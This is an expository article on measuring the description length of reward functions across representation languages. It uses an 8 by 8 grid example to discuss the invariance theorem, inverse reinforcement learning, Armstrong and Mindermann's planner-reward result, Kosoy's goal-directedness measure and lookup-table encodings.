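# Measuring the description length of reward functions in different representation languages

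## Reward functions, codes and the invariance theorem

A reward function assigns a number to each state of an environment, or to each action or transition in it. Researchers in reinforcement learning use reward functions to specify what an agent should achieve. In goal attribution, they instead watch an agent and choose the reward function that it appears to pursue. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and a common way to pick one is to take the simplest. Simplicity is usually measured by description length, the number of bits in the shortest description of the reward function in a given language.

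The description length of a reward function depends on the language it is written in. A rule that fits on one line of a programming language may need a long table in a language without variables or arithmetic. For general-purpose languages, the invariance theorem, which dates from the 1960s, bounds the difference in length by a constant. Most languages that people use to write rewards are much more limited, and the theorem does not cover them. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a goal to a sentence, which has a form and a meaning. They list eleven goal languages from the literature, with what each can express and what kind of computation it supports. The list does not cover description length, which they identify as a question that work on goals has mostly not addressed so far.

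### An agent on a grid

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The return of a path is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps from the start multiplied by γ^t. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

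One small environment, constructed for this text, will serve as the running example. It is an 8 by 8 grid. Each cell has coordinates x (from the left) and y (from the bottom), both running from 1 to 8. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. Four reward functions pay 1 in some cells and 0 in all others:

- "corner" pays in cell (8,8) only;
- "right column" pays wherever x = 8;
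- "chessboard" pays wherever x and y are both odd or both even;
- "scattered eight" pays in eight cells with no pattern.

An observer sees the agent start at (1,8), the top left, and move right seven times. From then on, it stays in the top right corner by moving up or right into the wall.

This behaviour is optimal for "corner", since no shorter route exists, and for "right column", since seven moves is also the quickest way into that column. Only what the agent does after arriving helps to separate the two. An agent that wanted the right column could also press down without losing any reward, so a long record without a single press down is weak evidence for "corner". "Chessboard" fits badly because after one step the agent stands at (2,8), where both coordinates are even, and it could have collected 1 for ever by pressing up there. Whether "scattered eight" fits depends on where its cells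 lie. The example includes it because it gives reward in exactly as many cells as "right column" but has no regularity that an ordinary description could exploit.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

"Corner" and "right column" are two of infinitely many reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour. Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why there are so many. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the optimal behaviour. The observed behaviour may also be optimal under two rewards that differ in substance, as it is here.

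Potential shaping adds a further family of rewards. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. In the return along a path, the added terms cancel to leave only −Φ(starting state). Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the optimal policies don't change. With Φ equal to x and γ close to 1, shaping "corner" adds a bonus for each step right and a penalty of about the same size for each step left. People would describe this reward differently from "corner", although both have the same optimal policies.

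Skalse and colleagues characterized this freedom exactly. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ share all their optimal policies if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies a condition at every state s. For each action, the expected value of R₂ plus γΨ(next state) must be at most Ψ(s), with equality for precisely the actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ acts as the value function for R₂, and because any Ψ can be chosen, the class of matching rewards is very large. An observer who sees only the agent's paths knows even less about the reward, which can vary almost freely in states that the optimal agent never visits, provided that no detour becomes worth taking. On the grid, the agent visits only the eight cells of the top row, so its path gives hardly any evidence about the reward in the other fifty-six.

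Any reward in the class will reproduce the agent's optimal behaviour in the same environment, so the ambiguity matters only when the attributed goal has to predict something new. For example, an agent placed at (8,1), the bottom right, climbs seven cells if its goal is "corner" but has no reason to climb if its goal is "right column".

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices random. They proved that demonstrations under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, recover such an agent's reward up to a constant. An observer with one agent in one environment has neither kind of evidence and needs another basis for choosing among rewards. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the problem, preferred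 the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A preference for short descriptions is another way to choose.

### From code lengths to prior probabilities

A representation language is a set of allowed descriptions with a rule saying which reward function each one denotes. If D is the rule and z a string of bits, D(z) is the reward that z describes. The description length of a reward R is then

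L(R) = the smallest length of any z with D(z) = R.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same definition for objects of any kind. If no string denotes R, the description length of R counts as infinite. The length of a description in a larger alphabet is converted to bits by multiplying the number of symbols by the base-2 logarithm of the alphabet's size. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) gives this conversion as a condition of fair comparison. Without it, switching from binary to hexadecimal would seem to shorten every description.

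Comparing lengths also requires a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111. The stream 0111010110 can only mean ADABC, and a reader can recognise each letter as soon as its last bit arrives. Ordinary binary numbers don't form a prefix code, since 10 is the beginning of 101. A standard fix is to put one zero in front for each digit after the leading 1, so that a reader can tell where the number ends. The number 5, in binary 101, becomes 00101, and a whole number k takes about 2 log₂ k + 1 bits.

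Prefix codes obey Kraft's inequality, which means that the sum of 2^-L over all codewords, where L is a codeword's length, is at most 1. For Bédard's four letters, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The inequality holds because each codeword can be read as the first digits of a binary fraction between 0 and 1. The fractions that begin with a given codeword of length L fill an interval of width 2^-L. Two such intervals could overlap only if one codeword began with the other, which cannot happen in a prefix code, so their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, any lengths that satisfy the inequality can be used for a prefix code. We can construct one by placing intervals of the corresponding widths side by side from 0, widest first, and taking the first L binary digits of each interval's left end as its codeword.

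The values 2^-L are positive and add up to at most 1, so a reward with description length L can be given the prior probability 2^-L, its probability before anyone has looked at the behaviour. Conversely, any probability distribution P over rewards yields a prefix code with lengths −log₂ P, rounded up. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same equivalence to read a complexity measure as a prior. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, drops the rounding and treats code lengths and log-probabilities as the same thing. Anyone who picks a representation language therefore also picks a prior over goals, knowingly or not. One extra bit halves a reward's prior probability, and ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

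### The two-part score

The minimum description length principle, which Grünwald's tutorial introduces and which goes back to the statistician Jorma Rissanen, picks the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. For goal attribution the hypothesis is a reward function and the data are the agent's actions:

score(R) = L(R) + surprisal of the observed actions given R.

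The surprisal of an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, which is the number of bits needed to record it. An action that R makes certain takes 0 bits to record, and an action with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The preferred reward function is the one with the lowest score.

The second term needs a model of how an agent with reward R behaves, including its mistakes. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βA). Here A is zero for the best action, and for any other action it is minus the return the agent loses by not choosing the best one. An agent with a large β rarely makes mistakes.

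Minimising the score amounts to Bayesian inference. Ramachandran and Amir introduced a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning, which combines prior knowledge about rewards with evidence from an expert's actions. The posterior probability of a reward is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the actions given that reward. If the prior is 2^-L, minus the base-2 logarithm of that product is the two-part score. In an invented example, reward A has a 10-bit description and leaves 6 bits of surprisal, while reward B has a 14-bit description and leaves 1 bit. A scores 16 and B scores 15, so B is twice as probable as A. If the agent keeps behaving the same way and the record doubles in length, A scores 22 and B scores 16, so B is 64 times as probable.

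The description length stayed fixed in that example while the surprisal grew. Statisticians often find this reassuring, because it means the choice of prior stops mattering with enough data. This is only partly true for rewards. If two rewards lead to the same Boltzmann-rational policy, no amount of data from that policy can separate them, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out. Their surprisals stay equal, so L(R) alone decides between them. Grünwald pointed out more generally that any hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, so a two-part score risks being arbitrary if the code for hypotheses is chosen casually.

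### The invariance theorem

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found the same answer to this worry in the 1960s. Call a language universal if it can express every computable object, as ordinary programming languages can. Description length in a universal language is Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The invariance theorem concerns any two universal languages U and V. It states that there is a constant c, which depends on U and V only, such that for every object x

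|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof consists of putting an interpreter in front of a program.

1. Because U is universal, someone can write an interpreter for V in it: a U-program i that reads the bits after it as a V-program, runs that program and prints the result.
2. Let q be the shortest V-program for x, so that q has K_V(x) bits.
3. The string iq, the interpreter followed by q, is then a U-program for x. Its length is the length of i plus K_V(x).
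4. The shortest U-program for x can be no longer than this one, so K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of i.
5. The same steps with U and V exchanged give K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + length of j, where j is an interpreter for U written in V. The larger of the two interpreter lengths serves as c.

A single constant works for every object x because neither i nor j refers to x. The third step relies on a prefix code so that the machine can separate i from q. Bédard writes the interpreter's part in a form that marks its own end. An object's prior probabilities under the two languages differ by at most a factor of 2^c.

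Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, expected c to be in the hundreds of bits for reasonable universal languages, not the tens of thousands. He concluded that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* was as good as uniquely defined. That is fair for a novel, but a reward function on a small grid is far shorter, and a few hundred bits can swamp any difference in complexity between two of them. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out that c can in practice be arbitrarily large, which greatly affects the measured complexity of short strings. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives the example of a language tailored to make a plain row of zeros the most complex string. Excluding such languages would require an account of which languages are reasonable.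 That is still an open problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) acknowledge in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Goal attribution depends on the order of the scores, which the invariance theorem guarantees across languages only when the gap between them is large enough. Suppose reward A is shorter than reward B by g bits in language U. In language V, A may be longer than it was in U by up to the length of j, an interpreter for U written in V, and B may be shorter by up to the length of i, an interpreter for V written in U. The order is therefore guaranteed only if g exceeds the sum of the two lengths. If each interpreter is 300 bits long, A must be more than 600 bits shorter than B in U.

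### Small languages

The whole proof depends on its first step, which is impossible in a small language. If every description in a language is a list of cells, for example, no description can mean "read what follows as a formula", so there is no string i to put in front. A short description in another language therefore does not guarantee a short one in the list language.

The invariance theorem holds in only one direction between a universal language U and a small language S. If a computer can decode S's descriptions, U can express an interpreter for S, so K_U(R) ≤ L_S(R) + c for every reward R, where c is a constant. The shortest description in S can therefore be at most c shorter than the shortest in U, but there is no limit on how much longer it can be. Between two small languages, there may be no constant bound in either direction.

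The failure also occurs in languages much richer than lists. A designer who wants a number for every state has good reason to use a language in which every program halts. But a diagonal argument shows that such a language cannot express its own interpreter if it allows ordinary arithmetic and substitution. If the programs are numbered and one of them computes E(n, m), the output of program n on input m, then some program k outputs E(n, n) + 1 on input n. On input k, program k must therefore output E(k, k) + 1, but its output is E(k, k) by definition, which is a contradiction. Universal languages avoid this because program k may never halt on input k, in which case E(k, k) has no value.

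Descriptions can be much longer in a language that guarantees halting. According to *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, Manuel Blum was the first to prove that moving to a more restrictive language can lose succinctness. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) describes the effect in terms of proofs, where a program that must certify its own halting can be longer, without any bound, than one whose halting proof is supplied by somebody else. A proven difference in how fast descriptions grow in two languages is called a succinctness gap. One of the widest known is between finite automata, which read symbols while keeping track of a fixed number of internal states, and context-free grammars, which build strings by rules that can call themselves. Meyer and Fischer proved that, even for patterns that both can describe, no computable function of the grammar's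 size limits the size of the automaton. *Descriptional Complexity of Finite Automata* (2023) presents this result as the first of its type.

Gaps of this sort concern infinite families of objects, but the grid has only 64 cells and so allows only 2^64 different rewards with values 0 and 1. If two languages can each describe all of these rewards, the largest difference in description length is a constant that bounds the difference for every reward. This constant may be uninformative, as a smaller case shows.

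Suppose two languages describe the same 1,025 rewards. In the first, reward A has the codeword 0, and each of the others has a 1 followed by ten bits that identify it. In the second, reward B has the codeword 0, and each of the others, including A, has an eleven-bit codeword. Both are prefix codes. A takes 1 bit in the first language and 11 in the second, so its translation overhead, the extra bits an object needs in one language compared with another, is 10 bits. The bound over the whole set is also 10 bits, nearly as much as the longest description in either language. An observer using the first language initially considers A 1,024 times as probable as B, and an observer using the second starts with the odds reversed. If A and B predict the same behaviour, observing it won't change either observer's odds, so the two will never agree on which reward is more probable.

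No language can give every reward a short description. Kraft's inequality allows at most 2^m rewards to have descriptions of m bits or fewer, so a short description for one reward leaves less room for short descriptions of others.

Small languages are useful mainly because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, another program could use it to run through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds B. That program would need a fixed number of bits plus about 2 log₂ B to encode B. For large B this total is less than B, which contradicts the string's complexity being greater than B. Grünwald recommends choosing a language restricted enough that one can always find the shortest description, but rich enough to compress most of the objects that look regular. Such a language will miss some regularities, and knowledge of the subject should guide which ones.

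On the grid, that knowledge enters through the primitives, which are the features, symbols or functions that a language supplies and whose definitions do not count towards the description length. A primitive for "x = 8" shortens the description of "right column", and one for odd and even numbers shortens the description of "chessboard". If a designer happened to include the eight scattered cells as a named region, the description of "scattered eight" would be as short as either.

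## Unrestricted programs: two results on simplicity and goals

Python is a universal language, so any Python program can serve as a description. Suppose we describe a reward on the grid with a Python expression in x and y, using 8 bits per character plus 8 bits for an end mark, which makes the code a prefix code. Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0, so short expressions can describe three of the four rewards.

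| Reward | Expression | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| right column | `x>7` | 32 |
| corner | `x*y>63` | 56 |
| chessboard | `x%2==y%2` | 72 |
| scattered eight | `N>>x+8*y-9&1` | up to 256 |

N stands for a number of up to 20 decimal digits whose binary digits mark the rewarded cells. The lengths are upper bounds. For example, `x&y>7` also denotes "corner" and is one character shorter.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) opens with a construction that can overturn any such order. Given a string of a million random bits and an ordinary universal machine, one can build a second machine that prints the string when its program is 0 and, when the program begins with 1, runs the rest of it on the first machine. The second machine is still universal, but it shortens the string's description from about a million bits to one. The same construction works on the grid. If 0 denotes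 "scattered eight" and 1 introduces a Python expression, "scattered eight" takes 1 bit and "right column" takes 33.

The invariance theorem holds between Python and this altered language, with a constant of a few hundred bits, because a Python program that imitates the altered language has to store the eight cells. No 0-or-1 reward on the grid needs more than 256 bits (32 characters) in Python, and an interpreter for another practical language, such as Lisp, is far longer than that. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about whether Python and Lisp put any two rewards on the grid in the same order.

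### Planners and rewards

The two-part score assumes a fixed model of how the agent turns its reward into actions. People systematically depart from any such model, so Armstrong and Mindermann (NeurIPS 2018) let the observer infer the model too. They call it the planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so further observation cannot help.

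Every reward is compatible with every policy, since some planner maps the one to the other. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a preference for short descriptions would narrow the choice. They constructed three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

- The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward R_π pays 1 for the action that π would take and 0 for any other.
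- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −R_π.

A fourth construction takes any compatible pair (p, R) and reverses both signs. The planner −p treats a reward R as p would treat −R, so (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R). For example, an agent that seeks the corner and plans well can also be described as one that wants to avoid the corner and plans as badly as possible.

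The grid shows how short these pairs can be. An agent that presses right wherever x is below 8 and up where x = 8 is optimal for "corner" from every cell. With up numbered 0 and right numbered 1, the expression `x<8` gives its whole policy. The indifferent pair, in which the agent wants nothing, is the shortest of the three because it needs only this expression and a zero, four characters in all. The copying reward R_π is `a==(x<8)`, where a is the action, and a greedy planner adds about 20 characters. In the sensible pair, the reward "corner" takes six characters, but the planner needs much more code because it has to model the moves and walls and search ahead.

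If the observer fixes the planner in advance, the planner's length no longer counts. The copying reward still explains the policy perfectly, because an agent that plans ahead also earns the most by collecting 1 at every step. But the copying reward takes 72 bits to describe and "corner" takes 56, so choosing the shortest description now selects the sensible reward.

### Reasonable languages

To prove a general result, Armstrong and Mindermann listed six basic operations:

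- attach a zero reward to a planner;
- attach the greedy planner to a reward;
- apply a planner to its reward, which gives a policy;
- reverse the signs of a pair;
- turn a policy into its indifferent planner;
- turn a policy into its copying reward.

Chains of these operations give four maps. F₁, F₂ and F₃ take any pair to the three degenerate pairs for its policy, and F₄ reverses its signs. The F-complexity of a language L is the most that any of these maps can add to a pair's length:

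max over all pairs (p, R) and all i of K_L(F_i(p, R)) − K_L(p, R).

A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c. Every universal language satisfies this for some c, because a program for F_i can go in front of a program for the pair. The definition therefore excludes a language only once someone sets a limit on c, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave that limit to intuition.

The proof that the degenerate pairs are short takes five steps.

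1. Let (p, R) be the shortest pair compatible with π, and let m be its length in bits.
2. Applying p to R gives π, because the pair is compatible.
3. F₁, F₂ and F₃ carry out this step and then build a degenerate pair from π, so they produce exactly the three degenerate pairs for π.
4. In a c-reasonable language, each of these pairs has at most m + c bits.
5. Each is also compatible with π, so it has at least m bits.

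All three therefore come within c bits of the minimum. F₄ reverses the signs of a pair, which adds at most c bits. A second reversal restores the original pair, so the first also saves at most c bits. The sensible pair and its opposite therefore differ in length by at most c bits.

The proof does not show that degenerate pairs are simpler than the sensible one. If c is 10, the sensible pair could be 10 bits shorter than the degenerate pairs and have 1,024 times their prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their informal theorem, which says that degenerate pairs are simpler, is false in some languages. A language could give the sensible pair the codeword 0 and give all other pairs extremely long codewords. This is Müller's trick again, and the resulting language is c-reasonable only for an enormous c.

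### Is the sensible pair longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is well above the minimum, and they support this with three mostly qualitative arguments.

1. Human biases are intricate. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to fix the size of every such bias.
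2. Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, so a particular pair contains choices that the policy does not settle.
3. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences and have not found one.

A standard identity for Kolmogorov complexity helps to weigh these arguments. Because a compatible pair determines its policy, up to a constant

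K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*),

where π* is the shortest program for π and the last term is the number of extra bits needed to specify the pair once π* is known. The degenerate pairs have almost no such extra bits. The conjecture amounts to saying that the sensible pair has many.

The first argument does not establish this, since intricate biases make the policy long too. The biases would add nothing to the last term if the shortest program for human behaviour already worked by combining wants with a biased planner. The second argument concerns the right quantity, but choosing among a thousand acceptable pairs takes only about ten bits, which may be less than c. The third argument is weak evidence about length, because short programs can be very hard to find, even in a long search. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call it indicative and not a proof.

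The sign-reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. It fits all the behaviour and is within c bits of the sensible pair in description length, but anyone who acted on it would do the opposite of what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other ways of measuring simplicity. Penalizing running time does not rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Counting only the reward's length favours the zero reward, and counting only the planner's length favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to have similar lengths would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a simple rule could get around this requirement by splitting the states into two groups and using the indifferent construction in one and the greedy construction in the other.

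The theorem may not hold for small languages. For example, a language that can only assign numbers to cells cannot express the copying reward, because that reward depends on the action. Armstrong posted an earlier version of the theorem on a forum, with a note by Rohin Shah that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to other complexity penalties.

### Kosoy's measure

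Kosoy, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), rejects the conclusion that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function. Kosoy had earlier proposed a test that compares the length of a goal with the length of the policies that achieve it. The goal is a utility function u, which is a discounted sum of rewards, and the agent's beliefs about its environment form a prior ζ. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some u and ζ exist such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

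K(π′) ≥ K(u) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g.

Here ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and serves here as the description length of ζ. Suppose u takes 1,000 bits, ζ takes 500, and the shortest policy that does as well as π takes 10,000. Then π scores at least 8,500. A high score means that the agent's success can be explained in far fewer bits by stating its goal and beliefs than by writing out any equally successful policy.

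A reward that copies the policy π cannot produce a high score. Since π does as well as itself, its score is at most K(π) minus the length of the reward. A greedy planner recovers π from this reward, so K(π) exceeds the reward's length by at most the length of the planner. The score is therefore at most the length of the planner, which is a short, fixed program. The zero reward also cannot produce a high score, because every policy does equally well under it, including the shortest one. Neither can the sign-reversed reward for an optimal agent, because no policy does worse on it than the agent, so the shortest policy does at least as well.

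The measure can exclude these cases because it counts only goals that the agent achieves well. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning one that cannot be inferred from observations. They argued that some such assumption is needed, so the two positions are closer than the dispute suggests.

One objection to the measure was that a small wrapper turns any deterministic policy into a reward function, which gives reward only while the agent has done exactly what the policy would do. Every such policy then maximises some reward function that is almost no longer than the policy itself, and any method of compressing the reward function would compress the policy too. Kosoy agreed that this holds for the wrapped reward function but pointed out that others may be far shorter than the policy. The definition requires only that one such shorter function exists. A policy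 for which the wrapped reward function is the best available scores about zero.

The score also can't rise above a constant if a program can work out the optimal policy for u and ζ, because "the optimal policy for u and ζ" is itself a description of it, only a constant longer than u and ζ together. Kosoy first responded by counting computation as well as length, adding weighted terms for the memory and the logarithm of the time needed to prepare the policy and to run it. An agent then scores well if its goal is easy to state but hard to plan for. Kosoy later noticed that the version based on length alone also works, because the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so no program can act optimally under it. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* similarly worried that some very goal-directed programs might score low on ADAM, a later measure of Kosoy's, because explicit optimisation algorithms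 are short.

A high score might not identify a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that if two goals both give an agent a high enough score, a policy optimal for one is nearly optimal for the other. Kosoy later thought the formal statement was false, though another version might hold.

### The constant on a small grid

Kosoy says that changing the universal machine alters the score only by O(1), a constant that does not depend on the policy. That constant can still be larger than every description length on the grid. Suppose the environment is given, so the prior adds no bits, and the agent may start in any cell. The shortest Python policy that is optimal for "corner" is three characters long, for instance `x<8`, and takes 32 bits with its end mark. The "corner" reward takes 56 bits, so the agent's score is 32 − 56 = −24. For "right column", the policy of always pressing right takes 16 bits and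 the reward takes 32, so the score is −16. The policies are shorter than the rewards because planning on an empty grid is easy.

In a language where the codeword 0 denotes "corner" and 1 introduces a Python expression, the goal takes 1 bit and the policy takes 33, so the score rises from −24 to 32. If 0 instead denotes the copying reward `a==(x<8)`, that reward also scores 32, although the measure was meant to exclude it. Kosoy's argument about copying rewards still holds in this language, but it only caps the score at the length of a greedy planner, which is more than 150 bits in Python.

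The constant can become unimportant in larger environments, though it remains. A change of a few hundred bits would matter little to a score of 8,500. Only an infinite score is completely independent of the machine, and it requires a policy that no program can match.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, judged the most rigorous definitions too hard to compute in realistic settings. They replaced short utility functions with sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states or transitions. Their measure compares how probable a policy is under two ways of generating policies, such as solving for a random sparse reward and choosing actions at random. In one experiment, they generated 10,000 decision processes with ten states and four actions each, and trained classifiers to tell solved policies from random ones. The policies rated as more goal-directed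 tended to reach more states and stay in place less often. Counting rewarded states avoids having to choose a universal machine, but it makes a reward on any eight cells as simple as a reward on the right column.

### The search for a natural machine

If one universal machine were the natural choice, the constant would no longer matter. Müller made the most thorough attempt to find one, starting from the idea that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. The altered machine with the million-bit string can run ordinary programs with one extra bit, but an ordinary machine needs the whole string to simulate the altered one.

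Müller turned this into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one bit of its program, it acts as a machine that takes the remaining bits as its program, and this machine may behave differently from the original. Random bits therefore lead from one universal machine to another. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would be a natural weight for that machine.

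Müller proved that it does not settle. The proof uses a sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which random input turns M_i into M_{i+1} with probability 1 − 2^−i. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of moving along the sequence forever and never returning.

Some restricted sets of machines do have stable weights. But renaming the outputs of every machine in such a set by the same computable rule gives another set with stable weights, and nothing makes either set the more natural choice. Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the constant must fail for the same reason. The theorems cover only Müller's construction, and the wider conclusion rests on an informal argument about renaming.

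*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how a badly chosen machine can affect AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines an intelligence measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the top score on this measure.

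For any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter built a "dogmatic" prior. It gives a large weight to an environment that seems ordinary while the agent follows π but permanently stops giving reward after the first deviation. AIXI then follows π unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Following π never produces evidence against this penalty, so the bias lasts. An observer choosing between two rewards that predict the same behaviour has a similar problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* notes that extra exploration can help AIXI, but an observer who only watches cannot explore for the agent.

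One might accept only machines that can simulate a reference machine, and be simulated by it, with few extra bits. Leike and Hutter calculated this overhead for their dogmatic machine. If the agent disobeys only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine needs 10 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The reference machine needs about K(π) extra bits, plus terms that do not depend on π, to run the dogmatic machine's programs. K(π) is very small for a policy as short as `x<8`, so the rule would have to be extremely strict to exclude the bias. It would also leave open which machine should be the reference.

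Müller's renaming argument applies to the grid. If the cells are renamed so that the scattered eight take the names of the right column, `x>7` describes "scattered eight". The theory of computation gives no reason to prefer the old names, but the agent's moves do. A step to the right adds 1 to x under the old names, whereas describing it under scrambled names generally requires a table. The old names therefore give a shorter total description when it has to cover the moves as well as the reward. This is a reason to keep x and y as coordinates, but it does not determine how many bits a comparison or a multiplication should take.

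## Tables and lists of rewarded states

A lookup table describes a reward function without arithmetic, by listing a number for every state. Its length is the number of entries times the bits per entry. On the 8 by 8 grid, a reward that is always 0 or 1 needs one bit for each of the 64 cells, so "corner", "right column", "chessboard" and "scattered eight" all take 64 bits. Every table has the same length, so a reader knows where it stops without an end mark.

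### What sets the length of a table

The table's length depends on numerical precision. Its 64 entries take 512 bits at 8 bits each, and 2,048 bits at the 32-bit precision common in software. Each extra bit of precision adds 64 bits to the description of every reward function, so it doesn't change their order by length. Extra precision also allows new reward functions, since a one-bit table cannot give one cell twice the reward of another.

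The length also depends on what the designer counts as a state, even when the agent's task stays the same. Suppose a lamp in the top right corner switches on and off at random and has no effect on movement. If the states record the lamp only when the agent is in that corner, (8,8) becomes two states and every table grows from 64 to 65 bits. If they record it wherever the agent is, every cell becomes two states and every table grows to 128 bits.

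The largest differences come from the reward's domain, meaning the things to which it assigns numbers.

| Domain of the reward | Entries | Bits at 1 bit per entry | Bits at 32 bits per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| states | 64 | 64 | 2,048 |
| states and actions | 256 | 256 | 8,192 |
| states, actions and next states | 16,384 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

The last row is for a table with 16,384 entries, one for each combination of 64 states, 4 actions and 64 next states. Each action on this grid leads to exactly one cell, so only 256 of those transitions can happen. The other 16,128 entries have no effect on behaviour but still count towards the length.

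A larger domain also lets a table express more goals. For example, an agent might move back and forth forever between (8,7) and (8,8), although it could stay in either cell by pressing right. No table of rewards for states makes this strictly better than staying put. If one cell has a higher reward, staying there is better, and if the rewards are equal, moving is no better than staying. A table of rewards for states and actions can make moving better by assigning a reward of 1 to pressing up in (8,7) and to pressing down in (8,8). A commenter on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) gave a similar example in reply to the remark that some value function always fits a given policy. The commenter said this is true only if the agent can receive a reward at every step, because if all reward comes from a distant end, only complete indifference could explain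 an agent that keeps swapping between two states.

### When every reward has the same length

In a fixed-format table, every reward has the same description length, so differences in their two-part scores depend only on the bits needed to encode the behaviour. Suppose an agent never makes mistakes and chooses at random among equally good actions. Its seven moves along the top row take 0 bits to encode under both "corner" and "right column", because moving right is the only optimal action each time. In the corner, two actions are optimal under "corner" (up and right) and three under "right column" (up, right and down), so each press takes 1 bit under "corner" and 1.58 bits under "right column". After ten presses, the score for "corner" is 5.8 bits lower.

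Many other rewards tie with it, however. The cells below the diagonal from (1,1) to (8,8), where x is larger than y, are all farther than the corner from every point on the agent's path. A reward function that rewards (8,8) and some of these cells therefore makes the same actions optimal along the path as "corner" does. The one exception is (8,7), because rewarding it would make pressing down as good as staying. Each of the other 27 cells can be rewarded or not, so at least 2^27 reward functions, or about 134 million, tie exactly with "corner". They imply different behavior for an agent that starts somewhere else, and the table gives no grounds for choosing among them.

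A table with 256 entries can fit the record even more closely. If the agent always pressed up in the corner, a reward function that copies its policy could reward up and not right. Each press would then take 0 bits, and the copying reward would fit the record better than "corner" without being longer.

### Listing the cells that pay

Most entries in the table for "corner" are zeros. A shorter description gives the number of cells that pay and then says which they are. If there are N cells and k of them pay, the number k takes log₂(N + 1) bits, because it can be anything from 0 to N. There are C(N, k) ways to choose k cells out of N, so identifying the right choice takes log₂ C(N, k) bits. The total is

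L(R) = log₂(N + 1) + log₂ C(N, k).

The corresponding prior probabilities sum to 1. Each value of k has probability 1/(N + 1), divided equally among the reward functions with k rewarded cells.

| Reward | Cells that pay | Length as a table | Length as a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| corner | 1 | 64 | 12.0 |
| right column | 8 | 64 | 38.1 |
| scattered eight | 8 | 64 | 38.1 |
| chessboard | 32 | 64 | 66.7 |

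"Chessboard" is longer as a list than as a table, as is any reward function with 25 to 39 rewarded cells. Lists get shorter again beyond 32 rewarded cells, and a function that rewards every cell except one takes 12.0 bits, the same as "corner".

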